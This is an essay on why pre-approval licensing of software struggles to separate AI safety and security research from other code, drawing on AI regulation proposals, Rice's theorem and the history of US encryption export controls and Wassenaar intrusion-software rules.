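# Why regulators struggle to tell AI safety research from other code, and what it costs to approve software before it runs

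## What it means to approve software before it runs

Pre-approval of software means that nobody may do certain things with a program, such as publish, sell or run it, until a public authority approves. Governments have long required this kind of approval for medicines and nuclear reactors, but less often for software. The United States required licences to export encryption code in the 1990s, health regulators review software that works as a medical device, and since 2023 politicians and companies have proposed licences for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

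Any rule that requires approval before software runs needs a way to tell the software it covers from all other software. That gets harder when some of the people affected do safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm by testing them, studying their inner workings and building defences. Much of this research runs on the same code as capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. A rule about software can easily be both what lawyers call over-inclusive, covering things its drafters did not mean to cover, and under-inclusive, missing things they did.

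Governments have milder tools than pre-approval. A notification rule requires people to tell an authority about an activity but lets them proceed without waiting for an answer. Under after-the-fact enforcement, people need not notify an authority or seek its permission, but they may face penalties or lawsuits if something goes wrong. In the Stanford University study *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish licensing from registration by how much officials deliberate. A licence follows real review, while registration is closer to a formality. They also warn that the names mislead. American pesticide "registration" is in effect pre-approval, because the agency weighs costs and benefits in detail before it agrees. A disclosure requirement can also work like a ban if complying is expensive enough.

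After-the-fact enforcement is the default for most software, and it would be the cheapest choice here if it worked. In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, Kaminski (2023) argues that the known risks of AI strain the traditional liability model, which helps explain why American and European lawmakers turned to regulating risk in advance. The concern is greatest for very large harms, where a court judgment comes too late to help much.

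### Where a gate can stand

A government could in principle require permission before someone writes a program, publishes it, runs it, trains a model with it, or releases the result to users. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) adds assembling the hardware to this list for advanced AI, and sketches how separate licences might fit together. Microsoft would need one for the data centre, and OpenAI would need another to train a model there and a further one to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence with conditions at every stage.

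Smith argues against waiting until release to review a model, because a rival state could steal it from a badly secured data centre during training. Guha and colleagues report a related worry about models that a company uses only internally. But if the review comes before training, there is no finished model to test, so the reviewer has only the code, the data and the applicant's account of the plan.

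The code is a poor guide to what an AI model can do. A current model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, the program makes a prediction about a piece of data, measures how wrong it was, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The model's resulting abilities are stored in the weights.

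In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT, in about the simplest form possible. His *microgpt* describes it as 200 lines of plain Python. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), the model has 4,192 adjustable numbers, reads and writes 27 symbols, and trains on 32,000 names. Over 1,000 training steps, its error score falls from about 3.3, the score for treating all 27 symbols as equally likely, to about 2.37. It can then make up new names.

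If someone replaces the list of names with a file of emails, each ending in a mark for "spam" or "not spam", and raises the model's limit of 16 characters at a time, the same program will learn to predict the final mark and work as a spam filter. A frontier model begins the same way, but with a file that holds much of the text on the internet, settings that allow hundreds of billions of weights, and training that runs on thousands of specialised chips. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable of its time. According to the teaching page *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, every production language model contains the same six parts as the little program.

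Karpathy says everything beyond the 200 lines "is just efficiency", but that includes a great deal of engineering. Plain Python would never finish a frontier training run, and developers train their models further afterwards. An inspector could probably recognise the code that coordinates thousands of chips, but could learn from it only the scale of the work, not its purpose. This is one reason some laws set a compute threshold, an amount of training arithmetic above which duties apply.

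Even a finished general-purpose model has no single purpose that a reviewer could approve. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast such models with task-specific systems in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Developers train a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications, on examples with known answers, and an evaluator can test it on more of the same. Developers train a general-purpose model to fill in missing text, and others later adapt it to hiring, legal drafting or children's stories without needing to know how it was built. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as size and training compute. Wang and colleagues grant that these properties are easy to define and measure, but consider them poor proxies for harm and recommend regulating uses and impacts instead. That seems right for lending or hiring, where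 the user is a known business, but it is less effective against a thief who copies the model's weights or a user who conceals what they use it for.

### Why AI development is hard to see

Reactors and chemical works stood on expensive sites where their operators had to be present, so regulators knew who was creating a danger and where. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argued that AI development can differ in four ways. It can be discreet, because it needs little visible infrastructure, so a contributor can work in a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. It can be diffuse, with the makers of a single component scattered across countries. It can be discrete, when people who never coordinated design separate components years apart. It can also be opaque, because outsiders often cannot inspect or reverse-engineer the parts.

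Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. By April 2015 its users had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people from at least four countries made nineteen changes, and some of their profiles gave no location. Scherer noted that contributors to such a library often have no way of knowing who will use it later. This may be his most awkward observation for a rule based on purpose, because even an honest applicant could not say what the software would be used for.

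Scherer still thought regulation was possible. AI has no agreed definition (the standard textbook offers eight), so any legal one will probably cover too much or too little, but courts often work with imprecise terms. Although one person with a laptop can do AI work, he expected the most significant advances to come from large, visible organisations, particularly if computing power proved crucial. Google had just paid $500 million for the AI company DeepMind. His prediction has held up well for frontier models. Smith describes clusters of thousands of leading chips, which many developers rent from a few cloud companies. Regulators can easily find the frontier laboratories, but much safety research needs only a small model and an ordinary computer, so they have little chance of finding the independent researchers who do it.

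Scherer proposed a new agency that would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Developers would have an incentive to seek certification because it would limit their liability. Someone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence. If the system was uncertified, everyone involved in developing or selling it would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and the victim could recover the whole sum from any of them. Applicants would submit the complete source code, a description of every environment in which they had tested the system, and the test results. The agency would then run its own tests.

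Scherer's proposal would exempt testing before certification from strict liability, provided it took place in a closed environment. The agency's rules might exclude tests on networked computers, robots, or machines above some level of computing power. The exemption depends on where the work happens and what systems it can affect. This is an advantage because an inspector can check containment without judging whether the researcher's motives are protective. But some safety research would fall outside the exemption, such as studies of how an AI system behaves with internet access or how the largest models differ from small ones. Scherer also conceded that a stricter regime, in which nothing goes on sale without approval, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

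### Whether an agency could do it

Guha and colleagues examined four common regulatory proposals for the United States: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, they asked whether the technical knowledge exists to carry it out and whether any agency has the staff and powers to do so. They found serious problems with all four.

Even registration, which sounds like the easiest requirement, depends on deciding which models must register, and there is no agreed measure of a property like catastrophic risk. A model that falls below the threshold at first may rise above it later, when a user finds a better way to prompt it or connects it to other software. A rule for one sector, such as health care, has to separate AI from the older decision-support programs that hospitals already use. There are also many models to assess. In 2023, Guha and colleagues counted over 120,000 on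 Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. Developers can also design around a criterion. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips, Nvidia made slower ones that fell just under the limit, and a developer could similarly tune a model to avoid triggering registration.

Licensing has all of these problems and also requires a standard for approval. Car-makers can crash-test a car because everyone knows roughly how cars crash, but nobody can list in advance the uses of a model with no fixed task, according to the Stanford paper. Developers also update their models often, partly to repair faults, and the agency would have to decide which updates require a new application. Requiring one for most updates would delay repairs, but requiring one for only a few would mean that the model in use soon differs from the one approved. Developers abroad might ignore the licensing requirement.

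The quality of auditing depends heavily on who oversees the auditors. The US board that oversees auditors of public companies expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022, even though financial accounting has had far longer than AI to settle its standards.

The study relies largely on analogy because the United States had no general AI model-licensing scheme whose effects it could measure. Its most useful warning is that a rule burdening outside researchers and open projects may leave the regulator knowing less, since much of what anyone knows about large models comes from them. Guha and colleagues write that researchers "should be mobilized, not encumbered." *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the study, lists useful safety research among the things licensing could impede, because the burden would fall hardest on those with the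 fewest resources. The study favours reports of harmful incidents, together with outside audits under a supervisory body.

### What no checking program can do

A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out, in general, a checker that could tell an agency whether any submitted program is dangerous. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behaviour, that is, of what the program outputs for each input, regardless of how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and in finite time, whether the program has it.

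The proof leans on an earlier result. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone did have a checker for a property such as "on some input, prints a working computer virus". A program that runs forever and prints nothing lacks this property. Let D be a program that has it. Now take any program M and input x, and write a new program T that first runs M on x, throws away the output, and then does exactly what D does. If M stops, T behaves like D and has the property. If M never stops, T prints nothing and lacks it. The checker's verdict on T would therefore reveal whether M stops on x, which Turing proved that no procedure can do in every case. So the checker cannot exist. (For a property that the silent program does have, the same argument works with a D that lacks it.)

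The theorem rules out only a procedure that is right about all programs. A procedure can still be right about many programs and return "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a single pass through a neural network, which always finishes. The obstacle in that case is the enormous number of possible inputs.

An agency can also require applicants to prove that their programs are harmless. Such a proof may be impossible to find, but a computer can check a finished one, and the agency can refuse any applicant who doesn't have one. It would then also refuse harmless programs whose developers cannot prove them harmless. Alternatively, the government can judge a program by its use and have a court determine what somebody did with it.

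Safety research poses a further difficulty, unrelated to Rice's theorem. Whether a program counts as safety research depends on why people run it, not on how it behaves. Two teams can run the same program to find weaknesses in a system, one to repair them and the other to exploit them. Engineers call such a tool dual-use, and even a perfect checker of behaviour would return the same result for both teams.

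### Errors, queues and evasion

In practice an agency would accept a screen that makes some mistakes, and people would then review the programs it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule covers 100 out of a million programs, and that the screen catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That would be excellent accuracy for a judgment about purpose. The screen would still flag 9,999 programs wrongly and only 99 correctly, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. If a person needs four hours to examine each of the 10,098 flagged programs, the review takes 5,049 eight-hour days, or roughly twenty years for one full-time employee.

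This happens far more because covered programs are rare than because the screen is poor. If the same screen were applied to 200 programs, 100 of them covered, it would flag 100 and be right about 99. That is a strong argument for requiring approval where there are few candidates and many of them matter, such as at the largest data centres, and against requiring it where people write code.

Delay behaves in an equally lopsided way. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where applications arrive at random and the time each review takes varies at random, the average time from application to decision is

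1 / (capacity − arrivals).

If an office can handle 10 applications a week and receives 9, applicants wait an average of one week for a decision. If it receives 9.9, a tenth more, the average wait rises to ten weeks, and at 10 the backlog grows without limit. One resubmission for every ten new applications, for instance because of updated models, would be enough to raise the load from 9 to 9.9. Increasing capacity to 11 a week would cut the wait at 9.9 applications to about six days.

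An agency that can't afford spare capacity can shorten each review instead. In the United States, the median review of a new drug took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018, the median for standard applications was 10.1 months. Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that reviews may have become faster partly because regulators relied on less evidence.

Finally, people have to apply. A researcher who cared only about personal advantage would comply if

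cost of delay < chance of detection × penalty.

If waiting for approval costs a researcher $20,000 in lost time and the authority catches one violator in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed $2 million before complying is cheaper than breaking the rule. If the authority catches half of violators, the threshold falls to $40,000. The chance of being caught is near one in two for a frontier laboratory with a vast data centre, and near one in a hundred or lower for somebody working alone at home. Raising the penalty may cost the authority less than catching more violators, but courts and officials tend to balk at ruining a person over a missing form.

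American clinical trials show that expected penalties only partly explain whether people follow rules. Sponsors must report their results to a federal database and can be fined thousands of dollars a day for reporting late. But officials have avoided punishing anyone, so the expected penalty is close to zero. In a sample that Guha and colleagues cite, almost 55% of trials broke the rules. Sponsors of the remaining trials, roughly 45%, did report, although a purely self-interested sponsor would have had little reason to.

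People comply more often than the expected penalty alone would explain. Many work for a university or company whose lawyers insist on it, or depend on a funder who would be unhappy to learn of a violation. Others overestimate their chance of being caught. And many think they ought to obey the law, at least while it seems reasonable. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), which drew on interviews with Chicago residents, found that belief in the legitimacy of the authorities predicted compliance better than fear of punishment did. Researchers who wait ten weeks for permission to run a harmless program probably lose some of that belief.

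## Licensing encryption code in the United States, 1991 to 2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. For most of encryption's history, governments and armies did nearly all the work on it, and American law treated it as military equipment. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the President decides which items belong on the United States Munitions List, and exporting a listed item requires a licence. In the early 1990s the State Department ran the list, which included tanks, radar, body armour and cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information".

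This wording defines the covered code by what it can do, regardless of who wrote it or why. A program that protects a bank's payments has the same capability as one that hides a submarine's orders, so officials had to write exceptions for cash machines and some mass-market products. They also exempted published information and university research, but the federal judge Patel noted in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996) that this exemption applied only to "technical data", such as designs and manuals. Encryption software was a "defense article", like a tank, and remained controlled even if its author worked at a university and had already published it.

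Anyone unsure whether their program was on the list could ask the State Department for a ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. If the program was on the list, they needed a licence before sending it out of the country "in any manner", a phrase Patel thought would cover posting it on the internet.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, finished PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files. He did not ask for a license. PGP went onto the internet and soon had users abroad. Federal prosecutors identified him easily because he had put his name on the program. They investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Not knowing whether he would stand trial was, in effect, his punishment, and PGP kept spreading during the investigation.

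### Bernstein asks first

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish his program, Snuffle. It relied on a one-way hash function, which turns any input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly work out the input. The State Department controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this absurd, because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove it. The appeal judges in his case, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that the code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function. Snuffle could not encrypt anything until somebody added one, yet the rule covered Snuffle and not the hash function it needed.

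On 30 June 1992 Bernstein sent the State Department two program files and an academic paper. In his covering letter, *Commodity Jurisdiction Request for snuffle 5.0 software* (Bernstein 1992), he asked it to hand the matter to the Commerce Department, which had milder rules. Seven weeks later the director of the licensing office, Robinson (1992), replied that Snuffle was a defense article because it was a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm which is not incorporated into a finished software product". The office was prepared to treat a finished product more leniently than a piece of research. A commercial product containing Snuffle might escape State Department control, but Bernstein would have to ask about that separately.

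The reply did not make clear whether Bernstein could publish the paper. In the spring of 1993 he described the information hypothetically, and an official named Bryant answered that the office could not advise on hypothetical cases. In July he submitted five items separately: the paper, the two programs, a description of how to use Snuffle, and English instructions for programming a computer to do the same thing. In September he wrote again, arguing, "The instructions are not the technology." In October the department ruled that all five items, including the paper, were defense articles.

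Bernstein sued in February 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Four months later the department wrote that its ruling had never covered the paper. The foundation's *Federal Court Denies Government's Motion to Dismiss Bernstein Case* (1996) reports that Patel found it "disquieting" that officials had apparently classed the paper as a defense article for nearly two years and changed their minds only after Bernstein sued. The same rules restricted what the group could publish from the lawsuit. Its index, *Bernstein v DoS Exhibits filed with the complaint*, explains that it filed the Snuffle code under seal and had to leave it out of the court exhibits on its website.

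In July 1996 the department told Bernstein that he could publish or teach the English instructions, but would need a licence if his purpose was to help a foreigner operate encryption software. Officials refused to consider purpose when deciding how to treat the code. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever the exporter intended.

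### Foreign students and foreign readers

A researcher could break these rules without sending anything abroad. The State Department treated disclosing technical data to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even if the researcher only spoke about the data or let the person look at it. Lawyers call this a deemed export. For example, giving controlled technology to a French student in Ohio counts as exporting it to France.

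In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose new rules took effect at the end of December. The rules kept deemed exports and applied them to software. They also treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign access. Commerce exempted most other software if it was publicly available, resulted from fundamental research, or was educational, but it withdrew all three exemptions for encryption software. Officials therefore had a legal definition of research that they used for other software and chose not to apply to encryption. Clinton gave the reason in his order, writing that exporting encryption could harm national security even if similar products were available abroad.

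Commercial software got better terms. After a single review, a company could export mass-market products, or products with "key recovery", which lets a third party obtain the key. It could also export encryption with keys of up to 56 bits if it promised to develop key recovery. Companies could therefore bargain with the government over product design, while someone who only wanted to publish a method had nothing comparable to offer.

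Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post some short encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the export rules might stop him accepting foreign students into the class. He sued in August 1996. The following summer he asked the Commerce Department about his programs and his textbook, and it told him that four of the five programs needed licences. The textbook's first chapter, which contained encryption code, could be exported in print without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained the controlled code.

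### The book and the disk

Phil Karn, a network engineer, had already made the distinction between printed code and code on a disk look arbitrary. In February 1994 he asked the State Department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several strong encryption programs. The department replied that it had no jurisdiction over the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk holding the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. *The Applied Cryptography Case: Only Americans Can Type!* (Karn, 2010) mocks this position in its subtitle, because the department seemed to assume that foreigners could not type in the code from the book.

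Karn sued and lost. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Richey (1996) accepted that someone could scan the printed code or type it in. But Karn had conceded that this took more time and effort than using the disk, and Richey thought that was enough reason to treat the two differently. He declined to second-guess the President on whether controlling the disk did any good.

Patel took the opposite view in her August ruling on the Commerce rules for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997). The government's lawyers had conceded in court that the distinction between printed and electronic code would slow only less skilled people. She pointed out that the more dangerous people would probably be willing to do the work. The two judges agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether slowing people down was worth anything. Richey's view has some merit because many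 people won't spend days typing in code, but once one person does, everyone else can copy the result.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a new version of PGP as a set of books and exported them legally. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and released the program to the rest of the world. The Commerce Department had anticipated this and reserved a right to control printed code that was easy to scan, but it did not block the export of the books.

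The court records show how long some of these applicants waited:

| Applicant and item | Asked | Answered | Days | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Snuffle code and paper | 30 June 1992 | 20 August 1992 | 51 | Munition |
| Bernstein, five separate items | 15 July 1993 | 5 October 1993 | 82 | All munitions |
| Karn, printed book | 12 February 1994 | 2 March 1994 | 18 | Free to export |
| Karn, first appeal over the disk | 10 June 1994 | 7 October 1994 | 119 | Refused |
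| Karn, second appeal over the disk | 5 December 1994 | 13 June 1995 | 190 | Refused |
| Junger, textbook chapter and programs | 12 June 1997 | 4 July 1997 | 22 | Chapter free in print, four of five programs controlled |

All these waits were to find out whether the item needed a licence, and getting the licence itself would have taken more time. The State Department was supposed to answer within 15 working days, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation complained that the department had far exceeded that limit on Karn's disk. Karn waited 15 months from his first request about the disk to the final refusal.

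### What officials feared losing

The government defended licensing as necessary for intelligence gathering. William Crowell, deputy director of the NSA, told Richey's court that reading the communications of foreign targets was essential to national defence and the conduct of foreign affairs. He said the spread of encryption would make it easier for those targets to keep the United States from getting information it needed. In Bernstein's case, a State Department official gave armies on the battlefield, ships and submarines, terrorists and drug smugglers as examples of such targets.

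Karn replied that the programs on his disk were already available abroad, or so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey thought Karn could not seriously deny that, without the controls, foreign intelligence targets would have more encryption products to choose from. The government's lawyers added, in what seems to be their best argument, that a ready-made product was more dangerous than some source code on the internet. Most people, probably including many intelligence targets, use whatever comes with their software, so the controls could help the NSA even if they didn't stop anyone determined to get encryption. But this is a much stronger reason to control commercial products, whose makers are few and easy to find, than to control four pages of code by a graduate student.

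Nobody outside the agencies could check how much intelligence the controls preserved, and officials offered the courts no figures. The harm to research was easier to see, but it was also hard to measure. Fletcher and colleagues found that some cryptographers had begun to censor themselves for fear of harming future applications. They also cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had good reason not to voice their complaints, because they were at the mercy of the regulators.

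Licensing also harmed security, which the government's case left out. The same encryption that hides a smuggler's messages protects credit card numbers, medical records and private email. Fletcher, writing for the majority, observed that mobile phones and email were easy to intercept and that people's ability to shield their affairs had never been lower. Work on encryption was in this sense safety research, and regulators had no way to allow only the protective uses.

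### Why judges called the licence a prior restraint

American courts treat stopping speech beforehand as worse than punishing it afterwards. They call a government bar on speech before publication a prior restraint, and presume that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Patel quoted the Supreme Court's explanation that the threat of a later penalty "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it. A prior restraint delays the speaker even if an official eventually approves publication.

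The presumption against prior restraint applies only if code is speech. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In April 1996 Patel ruled that source code is speech, finding no meaningful difference between a programming language and German or French. In December she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then Clinton had moved the controls to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge them again. He won again in August 1997, but the order protecting him was on hold while the government appealed.

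In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one. Bernstein had never been through the licensing process, so the judges first had to decide whether he could challenge the whole scheme. The Supreme Court had allowed a newspaper to challenge permits for its street racks in this way, because such permits give officials regular chances to punish a paper they dislike. It had distinguished building permits, which rarely affect speech. Fletcher and Bright decided that encryption licences were like the newspaper permits, because they applied directly to source code, which cryptographers use to set out their methods precisely, much as mathematicians use equations.

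The majority then tested the scheme against the safeguards the Supreme Court had set in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time, the applicant must be able to get a prompt ruling from a judge, and the censor must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could not go to court and could appeal only within the department, which had to answer in "a reasonable time". Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the judges thought was hardly a limit. The scheme failed on the first two safeguards, so the judges did not decide whether the third applied.

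The court's objections were largely procedural. A licensing requirement with a firm deadline, clear grounds for refusal and quick access to a judge might have survived. The government could also have relied on an exception for publications that would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation, but it did not claim that Snuffle would cause such damage.

The government argued instead that it was regulating the code's function, not its expression. Fletcher answered that this would let "even one drop" of function remove the code's protection as speech. By that logic, she wrote, when the Supreme Court heard its famous case about a man who burned his draft card, it should have begun by asking whether the fire kept him warm. Judge Nelson, dissenting, thought that source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine. In his view, scholars sometimes used it to explain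 ideas, but most people wanted it for keeping messages secret and could not read it. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unlawful as applied to him, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

Nelson was surely right about most users, but scholars were the ones who had to ask permission before discussing their work, and for them the code was often the clearest statement of the idea.

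### From licence to notification

In September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the Ninth Circuit ruling in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before that panel met, the government changed the rules. From 14 January 2000, anyone could export publicly available encryption source code without a licence if they told the government where to find it or sent a copy. Exporters of public code therefore no longer had to wait for approval. According to a notice on the Politech mailing list giving Bernstein's side, cryptographers still had to send code to the NSA before showing it to foreigners, and had to wait for approval if the source code was not public.

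Karn let his case lapse, writing that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted". Software companies had also lobbied for years to loosen the controls, so the litigation was only part of the reason for the change. Bernstein thought even the new rules were too demanding and went back to Patel's court. At a hearing in October 2002, the government's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, said researchers working together at conferences need not email the regulators "every time they change something". Coppolino could see that a notification rule, which is little trouble for people who publish finished work once, would be a nuisance for people who revise code together all day.

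In 2003, more than eleven years after Bernstein's first letter, Patel dismissed the case because the government had given assurances that it would not apply the rules to Bernstein. Patel did not decide whether the rules were constitutional, and they remained in force. Bernstein could return to court if he faced a concrete threat of enforcement. In a press release, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, Bernstein (2003) said he hoped the government would keep its promises and leave him alone.

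### Code that acts as well as speaks

Junger's appeal produced the ruling that lasted. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Junger v. Daley*, compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He also wrote that courts should consider what code does when they weigh the government's reasons for controlling it, and that national security can outweigh free speech. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce it. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new rules.

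Source code is speech, but neither appeals court settled how much control the government may have over speech that a computer can run. Richey had assumed for the sake of argument that Karn's disk was speech, and he still upheld the control because the government's reason for it had nothing to do with the ideas on the disk. Patel acknowledged the difficulty in 1997, writing that "there is no clear line between communication and its consequences".

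Object code is an even harder case, and Fletcher and Bright expressly left it open because Snuffle did not include any and nobody had shown them that cryptographers used it to explain ideas. Their main argument, that people write source code for other people to read, does not easily apply to a finished program in ones and zeros or to a file of AI model weights.

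## Security research under export and copyright rules since 2013

A company can hire penetration testers to find out whether intruders could break into its network. The testers need software that can actually break in, because a tool that stopped short could show only that a flaw might exist. A criminal could use the same software. The test is legal because the network's owner agreed to it, but the program contains no record of that agreement. The security company Symantec objected to export controls on such programs, and its vice president McGuire (2016) told Congress in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that malicious and legitimate tools "are effectively the same tools".

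Protective and harmful security work still overlap after a tester finds a flaw. The software's maker usually wants an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, so that its engineers can see the fault and check that their repair works. In the 1990s officials could at least recognise an encryption program by what it did. A security tool does the same thing whether it is used to protect or to harm, so officials cannot tell the two uses apart by its function. This difficulty returned in the 2026 dispute over AI models skilled at finding flaws.

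### A definition meant for spyware

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states, 41 of them in 2013, that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each member then writes the controls into its own law. In 2013 Britain proposed adding surveillance tools to the lists. *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (Goodwin, 2016), a Microsoft lawyer's statement to Congress, describes the aim as keeping systems like those of the spyware companies Gamma Group and Hacking Team away from governments that spy on dissidents.

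The members defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software must also either extract or alter data on the device, or change "the standard execution path of a program" so that the program runs outside instructions. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and a few other things.

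The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement controlled the systems and software used to produce, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology", meaning technical information, for developing it. According to slides from the Arrangement, they did not control intrusion software itself because any infected computer would then be a potential export violation, so a traveller with a virus on her laptop might have broken the law.

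This two-step structure was meant to leave researchers free to exchange samples of malicious code. In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security Research … At Risk*, Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued that it failed, because researchers also need to exchange the tools and explanations behind the samples. Most of the examples below come from that paper and from a comment that Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, sent to the US Commerce Department. The example about abandoned software comes from McGuire.

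| Wording | Defensive work it caught |
|---|---|
| Defeats "protective countermeasures" | Rescue tools for computers locked by ransomware, which uses such protections to shield itself |
| Extracts or alters data | A Cisco program that recovered the keys to victims' files from the TeslaCrypt ransomware |
| Changes the "standard execution path" | Security patches from outsiders; Detours, a Microsoft library for monitoring and repairing programs |
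| Tools for "generation" | Research software that builds a demonstration automatically to confirm that a flaw is real |
| Tools for "operation or delivery" | Penetration-testing products; systems that repair software whose maker has abandoned it |
| Tools for "communication with" | Sandboxes, the closed environments in which antivirus companies study captured malware; training exercises |
| "Technology" for development | Detailed explanations of how a flaw works; paid courses at security conferences |

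A patch that defeats no protection would fall outside the definition, so the table makes the definition look slightly broader than it was. Bratus thought the requirement to defeat a protection narrowed the definition very little, because defenders have little interest in flaws that existing protections already block.

The phrase "standard execution path" caused a deeper problem. Bratus (2015), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, points out that a program's standard behaviour is whatever its developers intended, which nobody can reliably recover from the code. Developers have sometimes disowned a feature more than twenty years after writing it. The drafters had wanted a technical test that avoided judging anyone's intentions, but the one they wrote depended on the intentions of the vulnerable program's developers.

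Bratus and colleagues suggested controlling the theft of data instead. Their definition covers software designed to send out data that it did not create, unless the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator has given informed permission. This definition fits spyware much better. It still depends on a fact outside the code, whether somebody gave permission, but a court can investigate that.

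### The 2015 proposal

In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) set out how the Commerce Department planned to apply the controls. Exporters would need a licence to send penetration-testing products, or unpublished research on exploiting computers, to any country except Canada. Nearly all the usual licence exceptions would be unavailable. Officials would look favourably on exports to American subsidiaries and to close business partners in friendly countries, and could ask to see source code.

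They would also have presumed refusal for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities", without defining either term. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet repaired, so the presumption would have fallen on the flaws that most urgently needed repair. A rootkit hides beneath the parts of a system that users can see. McGuire objected that most of what penetration tests find is zero-days, and that antivirus products hook into the operating system much as a rootkit does.

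Commerce assured researchers that it would not control exploits themselves, information about the causes of a flaw, or anything published. But careful researchers warn a product's maker privately and wait for a fix before publishing a flaw. The useful part of the warning is often an explanation of how an attacker could exploit the flaw, which Commerce did intend to control. A researcher could therefore have published a dangerous flaw without a licence, but might have needed one to warn a manufacturer abroad. Unlike the encryption rules, which had mainly obstructed publication, these rules would have obstructed private warnings.

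Other members had interpreted the same text more narrowly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had backed Bernstein, noted that Britain's version did not cover vulnerability reporting.

### A thousand licences at one company

Commerce received almost 300 comments. Its summary in the Federal Register (2021) groups them into three complaints: the controls covered more than their drafters intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research.

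Symantec had been making fewer than a dozen filings a year and expected to need about 1,000 new licences at first. Microsoft expected to need hundreds or thousands. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, expected thousands and "maybe even tens of thousands", because emails, bug-tracking systems and even conversations might count as exports. Commerce estimated that the paperwork would take 58 minutes per application. Goodwin estimated six to ten hours, plus about 30 days for approval. By Goodwin's estimate, one person would have needed three to five years to prepare Symantec's first thousand applications.

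A 30-day wait for a licence matters because attackers can exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. When Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used web encryption, was made public in 2014, Symantec saw a surge of attacks within four hours. Microsoft receives unconfirmed tips about flaws more than 1,000 times a year. In Goodwin's example, a researcher in Switzerland sends a tip to an American engineer, who may need a licence to reply and further licences to discuss it with foreign colleagues. The deemed-export rule applies even to colleagues in the same office.

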